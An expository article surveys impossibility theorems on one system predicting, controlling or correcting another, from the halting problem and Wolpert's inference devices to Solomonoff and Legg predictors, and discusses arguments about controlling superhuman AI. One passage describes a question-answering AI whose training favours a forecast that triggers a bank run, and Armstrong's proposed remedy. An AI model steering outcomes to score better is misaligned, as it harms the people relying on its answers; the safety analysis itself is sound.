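# Impossibility results for one system predicting, controlling or correcting another

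## What does it mean to predict, control or correct another system, and what does an impossibility result say?

An impossibility result is a proof that no method of a stated kind can do a stated task. Mathematicians have proved many such results about pairs of systems in which one tries to predict, steer or stop the other. The oldest date from the 1930s and belong to computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve. Later ones come from game theory, information theory, complexity theory and the theory of sequence prediction. Since about 2016, several researchers have used these theorems, and new inequalities modelled on them, to argue that people cannot control an AI more capable than themselves. Other theorems show cases in which a weaker party can check, restrain or switch off a stronger one. How these results apply to real systems depends on how each proof defines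 "predict", "control" and "more capable", and the definitions differ considerably between branches of mathematics.

### Prediction, control and correction

In this section, A is the system that predicts, controls or corrects, and B is the other system. A predicts B if A states what B will do before B does it, as an astronomer does with an eclipse.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of theorems that bear on AI, defines control as follows. A controls B if A can influence B so that the world ends up in one of the states A wants. For example, a householder who wants a room to be between 19 and 21 degrees controls it if they can use a thermostat to bring the air to a temperature in that range.

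A corrects B if A changes or stops B after B has been built or has begun to act. For example, a driving instructor with a second brake pedal can correct a learner.

Prediction, control and correction can each occur without the others. The astronomer can predict the moon's motion but has no influence over it. A fence keeps a dog in the garden even if the owner has no idea where the dog will run next. The instructor can correct the learner's mistake without foreseeing it, provided the instructor notices it in time and has a working pedal. So it takes a further argument to get from a proof that A cannot predict B to the conclusion that A cannot control B.

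The definition of control also leaves open whether A's wishes are good. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that control is not enough for safety, since people often make unsafe choices themselves. They repeat Yampolskiy's earlier distinction between four kinds of control, which differ in how B treats A's requests. Suppose a householder tells an automated house to make the room warmer. Under explicit control, the house turns up the heating regardless of the circumstances. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense and stops at a tolerable temperature. Under aligned control, it infers what the householder wanted and perhaps shuts an open window instead. Under delegated control, it works out for itself what is best for the householder in the long run and does it, which many people would hesitate to call control.

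### Programs and the halting problem

Much of the theory treats A and B as programs. The standard account of a program comes from *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936). The Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem", is a question about logic that the paper settled. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square. Its program is a fixed table that lists, for every combination of state and symbol, what to write in that square, which way to move and which state comes next. For example, a machine needs only two states to print 010101... forever. In the first state it writes 0, moves right and switches to the second state, where it writes 1, moves right and switches back.

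Turing put no limit on the length of his machines' tape or on their running time. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that a proof that no Turing machine can compute something is therefore very strong, because no computer that anyone could build could compute it either. It adds that a proof that some Turing machine can compute it may have little practical value, since the machine might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

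Turing also showed how to write any such table as a whole number. One of his machines for computing 010101... becomes a 47-digit number beginning 31332. Once a program is a number, another program can take it as input, and Turing used this to design "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence". This universal machine reads the code of any other machine and reproduces that machine's steps. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory. A program can also take its own code as input, and the most famous proof in the field relies on this.

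The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever finishes. It is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly in finite time for every program and input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof, which starts by assuming that some program D always answers correctly. Another program, q, can then take the code of any program p and use D to find out whether p halts when given its own code as input. If D answers yes, q loops forever, and if D answers no, q stops at once. When q is run on its own code, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so D cannot exist.

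This is called a diagonal argument, and a table shows why. The table has a row for every program and a column for every program's code. The entries below are invented.

| | code of 1 | code of 2 | code of 3 | code of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| program 1 | **halts** | runs on | halts | halts |
| program 2 | runs on | **runs on** | halts | runs on |
| program 3 | halts | halts | **halts** | runs on |
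| program 4 | runs on | halts | runs on | **runs on** |
| q | runs on | halts | runs on | halts |

The row for q reverses every entry on the diagonal, so it differs from program 1 in the first column, from program 2 in the second, and so on. Program 4, for example, agrees with q in the first three columns but differs in the fourth. So q matches no row in a list that contains every program, even though anyone who had D could write q.

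Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur there. Turing instead proved that it is undecidable whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, and then whether it ever prints a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the halting version in 1952, and the phrase "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis's 1958 book. Turing certainly knew some such argument, though. In *An impossible program*, a letter to a computing journal, Strachey (1965) recalled that Turing had told him a proof in a railway carriage in 1953. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that a qualified credit to Turing is fair.

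If a program halts, running it for long enough will show this. A program that never halts can also be detected if it returns to an earlier configuration, because it will then repeat the same cycle forever. The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is false. The program D would mechanically settle that conjecture and many other mathematical questions.

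Researchers usually prove a new problem unsolvable by reduction rather than by building a new diagonal argument. They show that solving the new problem would also solve one already known to be unsolvable. In an example from Hamkins and Nenu, any program can be altered so that it prints a special character just before it halts and at no other time. On any input, the altered program prints that character if and only if the original halts. Anyone who could decide whether programs print a given character could then decide whether programs halt, so the printing problem is undecidable. The translation must start from the unsolvable problem, because translating an easy problem into a new one doesn't show whether the new one is hard.

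### What the halting theorem leaves open

"No method works for every B" means that for every A there is a B on which A fails. "For this B, no method works" sounds similar but means that there is one B on which every A fails. The first claim does not imply the second. Even if no single key opens every lock in a city, each lock may still have a key.

The halting theorem has the first form, and the second form is false for halting. For any one program and input, consider two deciders, one that always answers "halts" and one that always answers "runs on". One of them is right about that case, even if nobody knows which. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the theorem to argue for a limit on controlling AI, but likewise notes that the theorem does not rule out predicting whether some particular program halts.

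The order matters because, in the proof, q contains a copy of the D it defeats. A programmer can patch D with a special rule that gets q right, but the patched version is a new program, and the same construction gives a new q that defeats it.

A related theorem comes closer to the second form. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) recall in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* that, for some particular computations, mathematicians can neither prove nor refute that the computation halts. This claim is still relative to a fixed set of axioms, and stronger axioms may settle the case.

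The halting theorem is thus a worst-case result. It guarantees at least one failure for each method but does not establish how common failures are, and they can be very rare. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) mentions that the halting problem is decidable for machines with two symbols and two states. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) gives a procedure for machines with n states whose tape has a left-hand end. The procedure runs each machine for at most n steps, and it settles the question for a share of these machines that approaches 100 per cent as n grows. It works because a machine with a random table of instructions at first moves left and right at random, and almost always falls off the end of the tape before it repeats a state.

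That is a trivial reason for a problem to be easy, and Hamkins and Miasnikov call the situation unsatisfactory. Their argument fails if the tape is infinite in both directions. But on any kind of tape, about 13.5 per cent of large machines (1/e²) have no instruction leading to the halt state, so you can tell from their tables that they never stop. Bienvenu and colleagues point out that the share of easy cases depends on the programming language, since there could be a language in which most programs halt or hang for trivial reasons. They prove that for languages that come close to making every program as short as possible, the fraction of programs that halt doesn't converge to a limit as the permitted length grows. So "most programs are easy to predict" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how the programs are chosen. The average over random tables is irrelevant anyway if B was designed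 to defeat A.

A theorem also applies only to the methods its proof covers. In *Impossibility theorems in AI*, a short essay on his website, Brcic quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton on this limit. If someone proves that no method of kind X solves a problem, Lipton advises looking hard at methods outside X. He worries that people who write such proofs are often careless about whether X includes everything one might try.

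### Four ways to be more capable

Theorems in this area often assume that B is more capable than A, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

B may have more computing time than A. A chess program that searches for an hour will find moves that a one-second search misses. If time is the only difference, A could still reproduce everything B does by running B's program, as a universal machine would, but it would get the answer late.

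B may instead have a longer shortest program. The measure here is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal machine U; then K(x), the complexity of a string of bits x, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A million zeros have low complexity because "print 0 a million times" is a short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. There are 2^n strings of n bits and fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k can be shortened by more than k bits. With k = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. The choice of U matters only up to a constant, provided U meets a condition stated by Bienvenu and colleagues. For any other machine V, there must be a number c, the same for all strings x, with K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c. Roughly, c is the length of a translator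 from V's language into U's. It makes little difference for long strings, but for short ones it can be larger than the complexity being measured.

No program can compute the complexity K of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first with complexity above some number N. For large enough N, this longer program would still be far shorter than N bits, but no program that short can print a string with complexity above N.

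A program's length and its running time are largely unrelated. One five-state, two-symbol Turing machine, whose table has only ten entries, runs for 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape before it halts. A program that only prints a long stored list of coin tosses is itself long but finishes quickly.

A third kind of advantage is information. A card player who has seen the next card will tend to beat an equally clever opponent who has not, however hard the opponent thinks.

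The fourth is access to an oracle, an imagined device in computability theory that immediately answers a fixed class of questions, including questions no program can answer. A program with an oracle for halting could compute K(x) by trying every program in order of length, skipping those the oracle identifies as never halting, and stopping at the first that prints x. But the diagonal argument also applies to programs that consult an oracle, so no program with a halting oracle can decide halting for all programs with the same oracle. Hamkins and Nenu show that Turing's original question, whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, is as hard as this second halting problem.

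The word "oracle" has two other uses, neither involving uncomputable powers. Writers on AI safety use it for an AI whose only action is to answer questions. Such an AI would be an ordinary program, and Alfonseca and colleagues discuss it among the ways of confining a dangerous system. Software testers use the word for whatever they use to determine the right output for a test, such as a specification, an older version of the program, or a person who knows the answer.

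### Five sources of impossibility

Brcic and Yampolskiy group the theorems they collect by the mechanism that produces the limit. They see some mismatch of size in each, such as finite evidence but unlimited possible explanations. Their table also marks each result as proved, not proved or not rigorous.

| Mechanism | Where the limit comes from | An example, with the survey's label |
|---|---|---|
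| Deduction | Finite rules cannot settle every question about programs or numbers | Undecidability: proved |
| Indistinguishability | Different inner states can produce the same observations | Ashby's law of requisite variety, on how many distinct states a controller needs: proved "under perfect information and infinite speed" |
| Induction | Many rules fit the same finite experience | Unpredictability of superhuman AI: marked with a query about the definition of "superhuman" |
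| Trade-offs | No option is best by every criterion at once | Arrow's theorem on voting: proved |
| Intractability | A solution exists but needs too much time or memory | Theorems that shallow neural networks cannot cheaply replace deep ones: proved |

The halting problem and Rice's theorem belong to the first group. Rice's theorem extends the halting result to almost any question about what programs do. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security, which is a much weaker claim than that security is impossible.

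The table's remarks are most informative for the claims about AI itself. The remark on the uncontrollability of AI is "under degenerate conditions". The claims that nobody can fully explain or comprehend an advanced system's decisions have an "implicit proof sketch", and the survey's own three new results are also proof sketches. The table labels Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, "not proved". It gives the same label to the claim that an AI cannot be safely interrupted, which the survey leaves open.

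## Can a system be predicted if it can respond to the prediction?

A box with a green light and a red light receives a forecast of which light it will flash next, then flashes the other one. No forecast fed into the box can come true, however much the forecaster knows about its wiring. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) uses this device to reopen a puzzle that philosophers argued about in the 1950s and 1960s. The box needs no unusual parts, and its program could be two lines long, one for each forecast.

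People who keep their forecast to themselves can predict the box easily. An onlooker who sees "green" go in knows that red will come out. The forecaster, A, fails only because A's forecast helps determine what the box, B, does next. The halting proof has a similar structure, except that the program q must contain a copy of the decider it contradicts, while the box gets its forecast from outside. Setting each bit of a sequence to the opposite of a chosen predictor's forecast gives a sequence on which that predictor is always wrong.

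The box is also compatible with determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the present state of the world fix everything that happens later. Syrakos (2024) argues in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* that the puzzle has no bearing on determinism and only reflects the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove their own prediction. That seems right about determinism, but Ismael thinks the puzzle does count against Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intelligence which knew the position and motion of every particle could work out the entire future. If that intelligence were part of the universe, someone could make it show its forecasts to the box, and each time either the forecast would be wrong or the box would have to break down. Ismael thinks this is because no part of the universe could know enough. In Newtonian physics, a list of past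 events determines a later one only if the list is complete, because something missing from it might still interfere. An observer inside the universe can keep adding to the list forever without learning that it is complete.

### From Popper to Lewis and Richardson

In 1950 Karl Popper argued that even in a world of classical physics a predicting machine could not fully predict its own future, since the machine is part of what it has to describe. Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, was more interested in the person whose behaviour someone else predicts. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagined a super-scientist who examines your brain, writes down what is happening in it and shows you the paper. Reading a description of your breathing may excite you and change your breathing, but the scientist can allow for this in advance and find a description that becomes correct when you read it.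 MacKay held that no allowance could work if the paper described the part of your brain that takes in what you read, because reading the description would change what it described. The description could be correct if the scientist kept it private, but you would still be wrong to believe it.

MacKay gave no general proof that the second case is hopeless, and his breathing example is already a way round the problem.

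Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that keeping the forecast private would not help either. He considered a chooser with n options who would take the worst option over the best if doing so surprised the predictor. The chooser also has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what follows from it. If that information implied that the chooser would take option 3, the chooser would reach the same conclusion and take a different option, making the prediction false. The predictor's information must therefore imply either something false or nothing about the choice. A chooser who can reproduce the forecast can always avoid it, whereas one who picks at random would still match it with probability 1/n.

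Scriven noted that it would be easy to program a computer to behave this way. He also accepted that a chooser with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different forecasts at once. If one person tells the box "green" and another tells it "red", one of them will be right, though neither can know it beforehand.

In 1966 Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this proof tacitly assumes the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to finish, since otherwise its failure only shows that it was too slow, and the chooser has to finish reproducing the predictor's calculation. But how much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that each can work out the other only by going through all of the other's steps and then taking one more. If the predictor has time for 1,000 steps and the chooser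 for 900, the predictor finishes and is right. If the numbers are swapped, the predictor can only guess. They can't both finish, because each would need more steps than the other.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every possible predictor there is some chooser who escapes it, but they deny that any chooser escapes every possible predictor, which is what Scriven wanted to prove. Giving the chooser unlimited time does not help, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and the two might then calculate forever without either reaching a decision.

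Their objection works against Scriven's private forecasts but not against the box. As Ismael points out, a predictor that has to reveal its forecast cannot correctly predict the box, which waits for that forecast, however much time and computing power the predictor has. So computing power determines whether A can predict B only when B has to work out A's forecast without being told it.

### Wolpert's inference devices

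In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), David Wolpert gives a version of the argument that involves no calculation. He starts with a set U of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time. An inference device is a pair of functions (X, Y) on U. In a history u, X(u) is how someone has set up the device, including the question they have asked it, and Y(u) is the device's answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.

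Let Γ be any feature of the world with at least two possible values, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that in every history u with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 if and only if Γ(u) = γ.

In other words, for every question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?", some setup of the device must guarantee a correct answer. Wolpert's smallest example has three histories. The version below uses weather in place of his numbers.

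| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Sky at noon, Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

Under setup 1, the device always answers "Will it be clear?" correctly, since it says yes in history a, where the sky is clear, and no in history c, where it is cloudy. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where the sky is clear, so the device is also correct when it answers no to "Will it be cloudy?" The device therefore infers the sky under Wolpert's definition, although under setup 2 it would give the same answer if it were broken. Wolpert admits that a device can meet his definition by accident. This makes his impossibility results stronger, because a device that fails to meet a lenient definition will also fail to meet any stricter one.

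Every device fails on some Γ, and one such Γ is the device's own conclusion, Y. To answer "Is Y equal to −1?" correctly, a setup would have to make Y equal to 1 exactly when Y equals −1. No history can satisfy that condition, and every setup occurs in at least one history, so no such setup exists. The same proof covers a lamp that turns green when the device answers no and red when it answers yes. If someone asks the device "Will the lamp be green?", either answer will be wrong.

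Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. His second theorem is that two distinguishable devices cannot each infer the other. Suppose that two such devices, Bob (X, Y) and Alice (X′, Y′), could. Bob would then have a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Alice answering yes?", so Y = Y′ whenever X = x. Alice would have a setup x′ that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Bob answering no?", so Y′ = −Y whenever X′ = x′. Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history Y = Y′ = −Y, which is impossible because Y is either 1 or −1.

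Neither proof uses laws of physics, a speed of calculation or a number of steps. Wolpert (2007) stresses in *Physical limits of inference* that the results would hold in a classical universe without chaos, and even for oracles in the computability sense, if these could exist. They would also hold for a device that answered after the event, or one whose program already contained the value it had to predict, because the failure is in the conclusion it has to announce. Adding a second device for the questions that defeat the first, and a supervisor to choose between them, would not help, because the three would form a single device to which the first theorem also applies.

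Such general proofs establish little about any particular question. The first theorem guarantees that each device fails somewhere, but its example of failure concerns the device's own answer. Wolpert also proves that if the histories can be listed, then for every feature with three or more values, some device infers it.

The second theorem also does not rule out one device inferring the other. It does not depend on which device is more capable, so it gives no more reason to think that a person cannot predict an AI than that an AI cannot predict a person.

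### Control as a kind of inference

Wolpert treats observation, memory and control as inference too. The condition that Y = 1 if and only if Γ = γ does not specify the direction of causation between the answer and the world. A weather forecaster can correctly answer yes to "Will it be clear?" without affecting the weather, while a householder can correctly answer yes to "Will the room be at 20 degrees?" because they have set the thermostat to 20 degrees. The theorems cover both cases, so no controller can guarantee correct answers about every feature of the world, including those it tries to control.

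Wolpert's theorems limit only controllers that must also reach correct conclusions about the result. A garden fence can keep a dog in without reaching any conclusions, so the theorems don't rule out that kind of control.

He also defines strong inference, which combines control with prediction. One device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any setup and, at the same time, correctly answer either question about the other's conclusion. For example, an engineer strongly infers a program if they can run it on any chosen input and correctly predict its output. Two devices can never strongly infer each other, even if they are not distinguishable. Strong inference is transitive, so two devices that strongly inferred each other would also strongly infer themselves. They would then infer their own conclusions, which the first theorem rules out. But Wolpert shows that for almost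 any device there is another that strongly infers it.

### What happens when certainty is not required

These results concern guaranteed correctness, and the second theorem becomes much weaker if devices may sometimes be wrong. To measure a device's accuracy, Wolpert takes the setup under which it does best on each question and subtracts its chance of being wrong from its chance of being right. He then averages the differences over all the questions. Accuracy is 1 for a device that is always right and 0 for one that answers by tossing a coin.

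Two distinguishable devices can both have an accuracy as close to 1 as you like. In Wolpert's example, the combinations of questions that cause trouble are possible but rare. If each of the six histories containing these or other unusual combinations has a probability of 1 per cent, both accuracies are about 0.98, and Wolpert remarks that the theorem has become "barely true".

A substantial limit returns if people choose the two devices' questions independently. Wolpert proves that if each device has two setups, each with probability one half, the devices' accuracies ε₁ and ε₂ satisfy ε₁ε₂ ≤ 1/4. He introduces this as a result about probabilities of error, but the quantities in the theorem are accuracies.

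The proof needs only a little algebra. For setup i of the first device and setup j of the second, let r_ij be the average of Y × Y′. It is 1 if the two answers always match and −1 if they always differ. Let a = r₁₁ − r₂₂ and b = r₁₂ − r₂₁, so that a and b both lie between −2 and 2. The definition of accuracy then gives

ε₁ = |a + b|/4 and ε₂ = |a − b|/4,

and the product is |a² − b²|/16, which is at most 4/16. The two devices reach this limit if, for example, each always answers one question correctly and guesses the other. Each is then right three times out of four on average, which is an accuracy of 1/2. The same formulas show that ε₁ + ε₂ can't exceed 1. So if one device predicts the other perfectly, the other does no better on average than a coin.

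The impossibility theorem in *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (Altman, July 2026) is false, so the paper adds nothing to the older results. The theorem concerns a list of machines, each of which halts on every input in some finite set. For each machine, Altman defines a second set, which contains the inputs the machine rejects, provided it accepts at least one. He argues that no program can compute this second set for every machine on the list. But a program can do so by running the machine on each of its inputs, since there are finitely many and the machine halts on all of them. The proof fails because it relies on a list of all programs, including those that never halt, while the definitions require every machine on the list to halt. Altman also uses the theorem to argue that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions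 are easy to check, and that argument fails too.

### Secret forecasts and forecasts that allow for their own effect

The simplest way to predict the box is to keep the forecast from it. But people usually want forecasts so that they can act on them, and acting can reveal the forecast. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover him. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, and he may drive more carefully as a result. Scriven advises a predictor with secret information to save it for an occasion when there is a lot to gain, because using it will alert the other side. Revealing the forecast matters less if the action itself determines the outcome. A driving instructor who foresees a mistake and brakes reveals the forecast, but also stops the car before the learner can respond.

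Some forecasts come true even after they are published. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed how this could happen, as did Herbert Simon, who applied the idea to elections. Let p be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, in per cent, and let f(p) be the share the candidate gets once voters have seen it. The forecaster needs a fixed point, a number p with f(p) = p. A fixed point must exist if f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never cause a sudden jump in the vote. At p = 0 the vote is at least as high as the forecast, and at p = 100 it is at most as high, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 100.

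Suppose that a candidate would get 55 per cent if nobody published a forecast, but that some supporters drift away when victory looks safe. For every point by which the forecast exceeds 50, the candidate loses a quarter of a point:

f(p) = 55 − 0.25 (p − 50).

If the pollster publishes the private figure of 55, the candidate gets 53.75 and the forecast is wrong. Solving f(p) = p gives p = 54. If the pollster publishes 54, the candidate loses one point from the original 55 and gets 54.

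Scriven objected that Simon and others had overstated how widely this applies. Voters may react to who is forecast to win rather than to the size of the lead, in which case the vote jumps when the forecast passes 50 per cent. If a candidate would otherwise get 55 per cent, but 7 per cent of the electorate desert once the forecast goes above 50, then any forecast of 50 or less produces a vote of 55 and any higher forecast produces a vote of 48, so every forecast is wrong. If only 3 per cent desert, a forecast of 52 comes true. Scriven added that the pollster must know both how people would vote without a forecast and how they react to one. A rich enough opponent could repeat the research and make the forecast miss.

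The box is an extreme case of such a jump, since there is nothing between green and red. Probability forecasts do have intermediate values, but Scriven thought that a stubborn chooser could defeat these too, by taking an option 100 − r per cent of the time when the predictor expects him to take it r per cent of the time. This rule fails at r = 50, where the forecast is correct. To defeat that forecast as well, the chooser needs a jump, for example by always taking the option when r is 50 or less and never taking it otherwise. Reflective oracles, which give consistent probabilities even for programs that consult them, remove such jumps by allowing random answers at the critical value.

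### Answers that change what they describe

There may be several fixed points, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which one a forecaster should publish. Suppose depositors trust a question-answering AI and ask it whether a bank will fail. If it puts the chance at 100 per cent, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it puts the chance at 10 per cent, they stay calm and the bank fails in one case out of ten, so either answer would be accurate.

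Suppose developers train the AI to minimise the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The answer "100 per cent" has an error of zero. The answer "10 per cent" has an average error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Training therefore favours the answer that ruins the bank, even if the AI has no wish to harm anyone, because that answer makes the outcome easier to predict.

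Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, has proposed scoring such a system only on answers that nobody reads. After the AI has answered, a random event with some small probability e determines whether a machine hides the answer from everyone. If the answer stays hidden, the developers wait to see what happens and score the AI on its accuracy. If people do read the answer, the AI gets a fixed score c whatever it said. Its expected score is

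e × (expected accuracy when nobody reads the answer) + (1 − e) × c.

Only the first term depends on the answer, and in that case nobody reads the answer, so it can't influence anyone. The AI therefore does best by describing what would happen if it stayed silent. If the bank would have a 10 per cent chance of failing without any announcement, the best answer is 10 per cent, and the AI no longer has an incentive to cause a panic.

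The proposal avoids the fixed-point problem by asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the election example, an AI scored in this way would answer 55, the share the candidate would get without a published forecast. Once people read that answer, the candidate gets 53.75, so the answer is wrong about the election that takes place. Such answers are most useful when readers want to know how things stand before they react. The developers must also be willing to actually hide some answers, including ones they badly want to see, and if e is very small they will have few scored cases to train on. The argument also assumes that training does not lead the AI to pursue anything beyond its score on the current question. It fails if other systems give the public similar answers, because people can still react to those when one AI's answer is hidden.

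## How complex must a predictor be, and can it predict something more intelligent than itself?

Unlike the box with two lights, a program that contains a copy of a predictor can defeat that predictor without being told the forecast. The length of such a program limits how general a predictor can be. In the mathematical setting, B produces an infinite sequence of bits, one bit at a time, and A tries to predict them.

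### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, described a predictor that combines all the predictors a program could implement. Each predictor has a starting weight. After every bit, each one assigns a probability to the next bit being 1, and Solomonoff's forecast is the weighted average of these probabilities. When the next bit arrives, the method multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability it gave that bit, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A predictor that keeps doing badly soon has almost no effect on the forecast.

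Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof that the combination does well on every sequence. Charge a predictor −log₂ q whenever it gave probability q to the bit that occurred, so that a forecast of 1/2 costs 1 and a forecast of 1/4 costs 2. Let M(x) be the probability that the combination gives to a whole string x, and P(x) the probability given by one particular predictor with starting weight w. M(x) is a sum in which w × P(x) is one of the terms, so M(x) ≥ w × P(x), and therefore

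−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + log₂(1/w).

However long the sequence gets, the combination's total log loss exceeds the other predictor's by at most log₂(1/w). Suppose w is 1/1,024 and the other predictor forecasts every bit correctly and with certainty. Its loss is zero, so the combination's total loss is at most 10. Each time the combination gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, its total loss grows by at least 1, so this can happen at most ten times.

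No program can carry out this method, because it would first have to separate the programs that always produce a forecast from those that sometimes run forever. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a more general argument in 1963. For any predictor that a program can implement, another program can compute the predictor's forecast at each step and output a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. Solomonoff's predictor would learn the resulting sequence, because a program generates it, but the original predictor never will.

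The mathematician Leonid Levin later found a version that a program can at least approximate. The program can calculate increasing lower bounds on the probability of a string, and these approach the true value. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and approximations to a ratio can go up and down, so nobody can tell how close they are. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who wants a forecast before the next bit arrives has to stop the calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it.

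*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two common defences of the theory conflict. The first is that although the forecasts depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, the choice stops mattering in the long run. The second is that people can use approximations, since nobody can compute the forecasts themselves. But a computable approximation may never converge on the right forecasts, so the first defence may not hold for it.

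### A predictor that is always wrong

Could a short program be nearly as general as Solomonoff's method? Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that it could not. His predictors answer 0 or 1 rather than giving probabilities, and they have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor can "learn to predict" a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. In symbols, p learns the sequence x₁x₂x₃… if there is a number m such that

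p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

Nobody has to know m, so a predictor may have made its last mistake without anyone being able to tell.

The complexity K of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Every sequence with such a program has a predictor of about the same length, which runs the program and reads off the next bit. But for every predictor p, there is also a sequence on which p is wrong every time. A program can produce this sequence by repeatedly running p on the bits written so far and writing the opposite of its prediction. This program consists of p and c bits of instructions for reversing its predictions, so the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c.

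Consider a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far and guesses 0 if there is a tie.

| Bits so far | More common bit | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The majority predictor guesses whichever bit has appeared more often so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. It gets every bit of 101010… wrong, because the counts are tied after every even number of bits and there is one extra 1 after every odd number. A second predictor, which starts with 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit, gets only the first bit of this sequence wrong. But it gets every bit of 11111… wrong, while the majority predictor is right from the second bit onwards.

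Guessing at random doesn't help the predictor much. Legg notes that the program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each bit and write the less likely one, so the predictor does no better than chance.

### How long a general predictor has to be

Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It does not learn the sequence on which it is always wrong, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. The sequence's complexity is also at most K(p) + c, so K(p) must be greater than n − c. A predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be at least that complex, apart from the constant.

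Legg also shows that a predictor need not be much longer than this. His predictor uses the number h of programs of at most n bits that write infinite sequences. To predict the next bit after seeing k bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have each written k + 1 bits. It then discards those that disagree with the k bits seen so far and predicts the next bit written by the first remaining program. The predictor needs h to determine when to stop waiting for slow programs. For small k, the h programs may include some that later stop producing output, but for large enough k, only programs that write infinite sequences reach k + 1 bits. Any of these that writes the wrong sequence eventually disagrees with the bits seen, so for large enough k every remaining program produces the right sequence.

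Since h is less than 2^(n+1), it takes n + 1 bits to write down, plus about 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where it ends. For n = 1,000, the total is about 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount for the rest of the program. The proof shows that this predictor exists but gives no way to find h.

Legg's lower bound shows that for every predictor there is a sequence it fails to learn. He also proves that for every n there is a single sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, and its complexity is only slightly more than n. To construct it, he combines all the predictors shorter than n bits into one that always follows whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. He then takes the sequence on which this combined predictor is always wrong. At every step the predictor with the fewest mistakes makes another one, so every short predictor makes infinitely many.

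### Limits on time and on proof

The lower bound still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time, because reversing a predicted bit takes almost no time. A predictor with limited time for each forecast will always be wrong about some sequence that takes only slightly longer to produce than the forecasts themselves.

A short predictor can be enough if B has limited time and the predictor does not. Legg describes one that learns every sequence whose nth bit appears within 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of length n or less for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit of the first one whose output matches those n bits. Any machine that keeps producing bits at a steady rate meets this condition, provided it runs a fixed program and gets no outside input. Therefore, only sequences that nobody could compute in practice require a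 complex predictor.

This predictor is also useless in practice. It needs up to about 4 trillion steps to predict the 21st bit, and up to about 6 × 10^60 to predict the 101st. If B's shortest program is a million bits long, the search doesn't reach it until B has produced a million bits. So for real machines, the obstacle is how much computation and data the search needs, rather than the length of the predictor.

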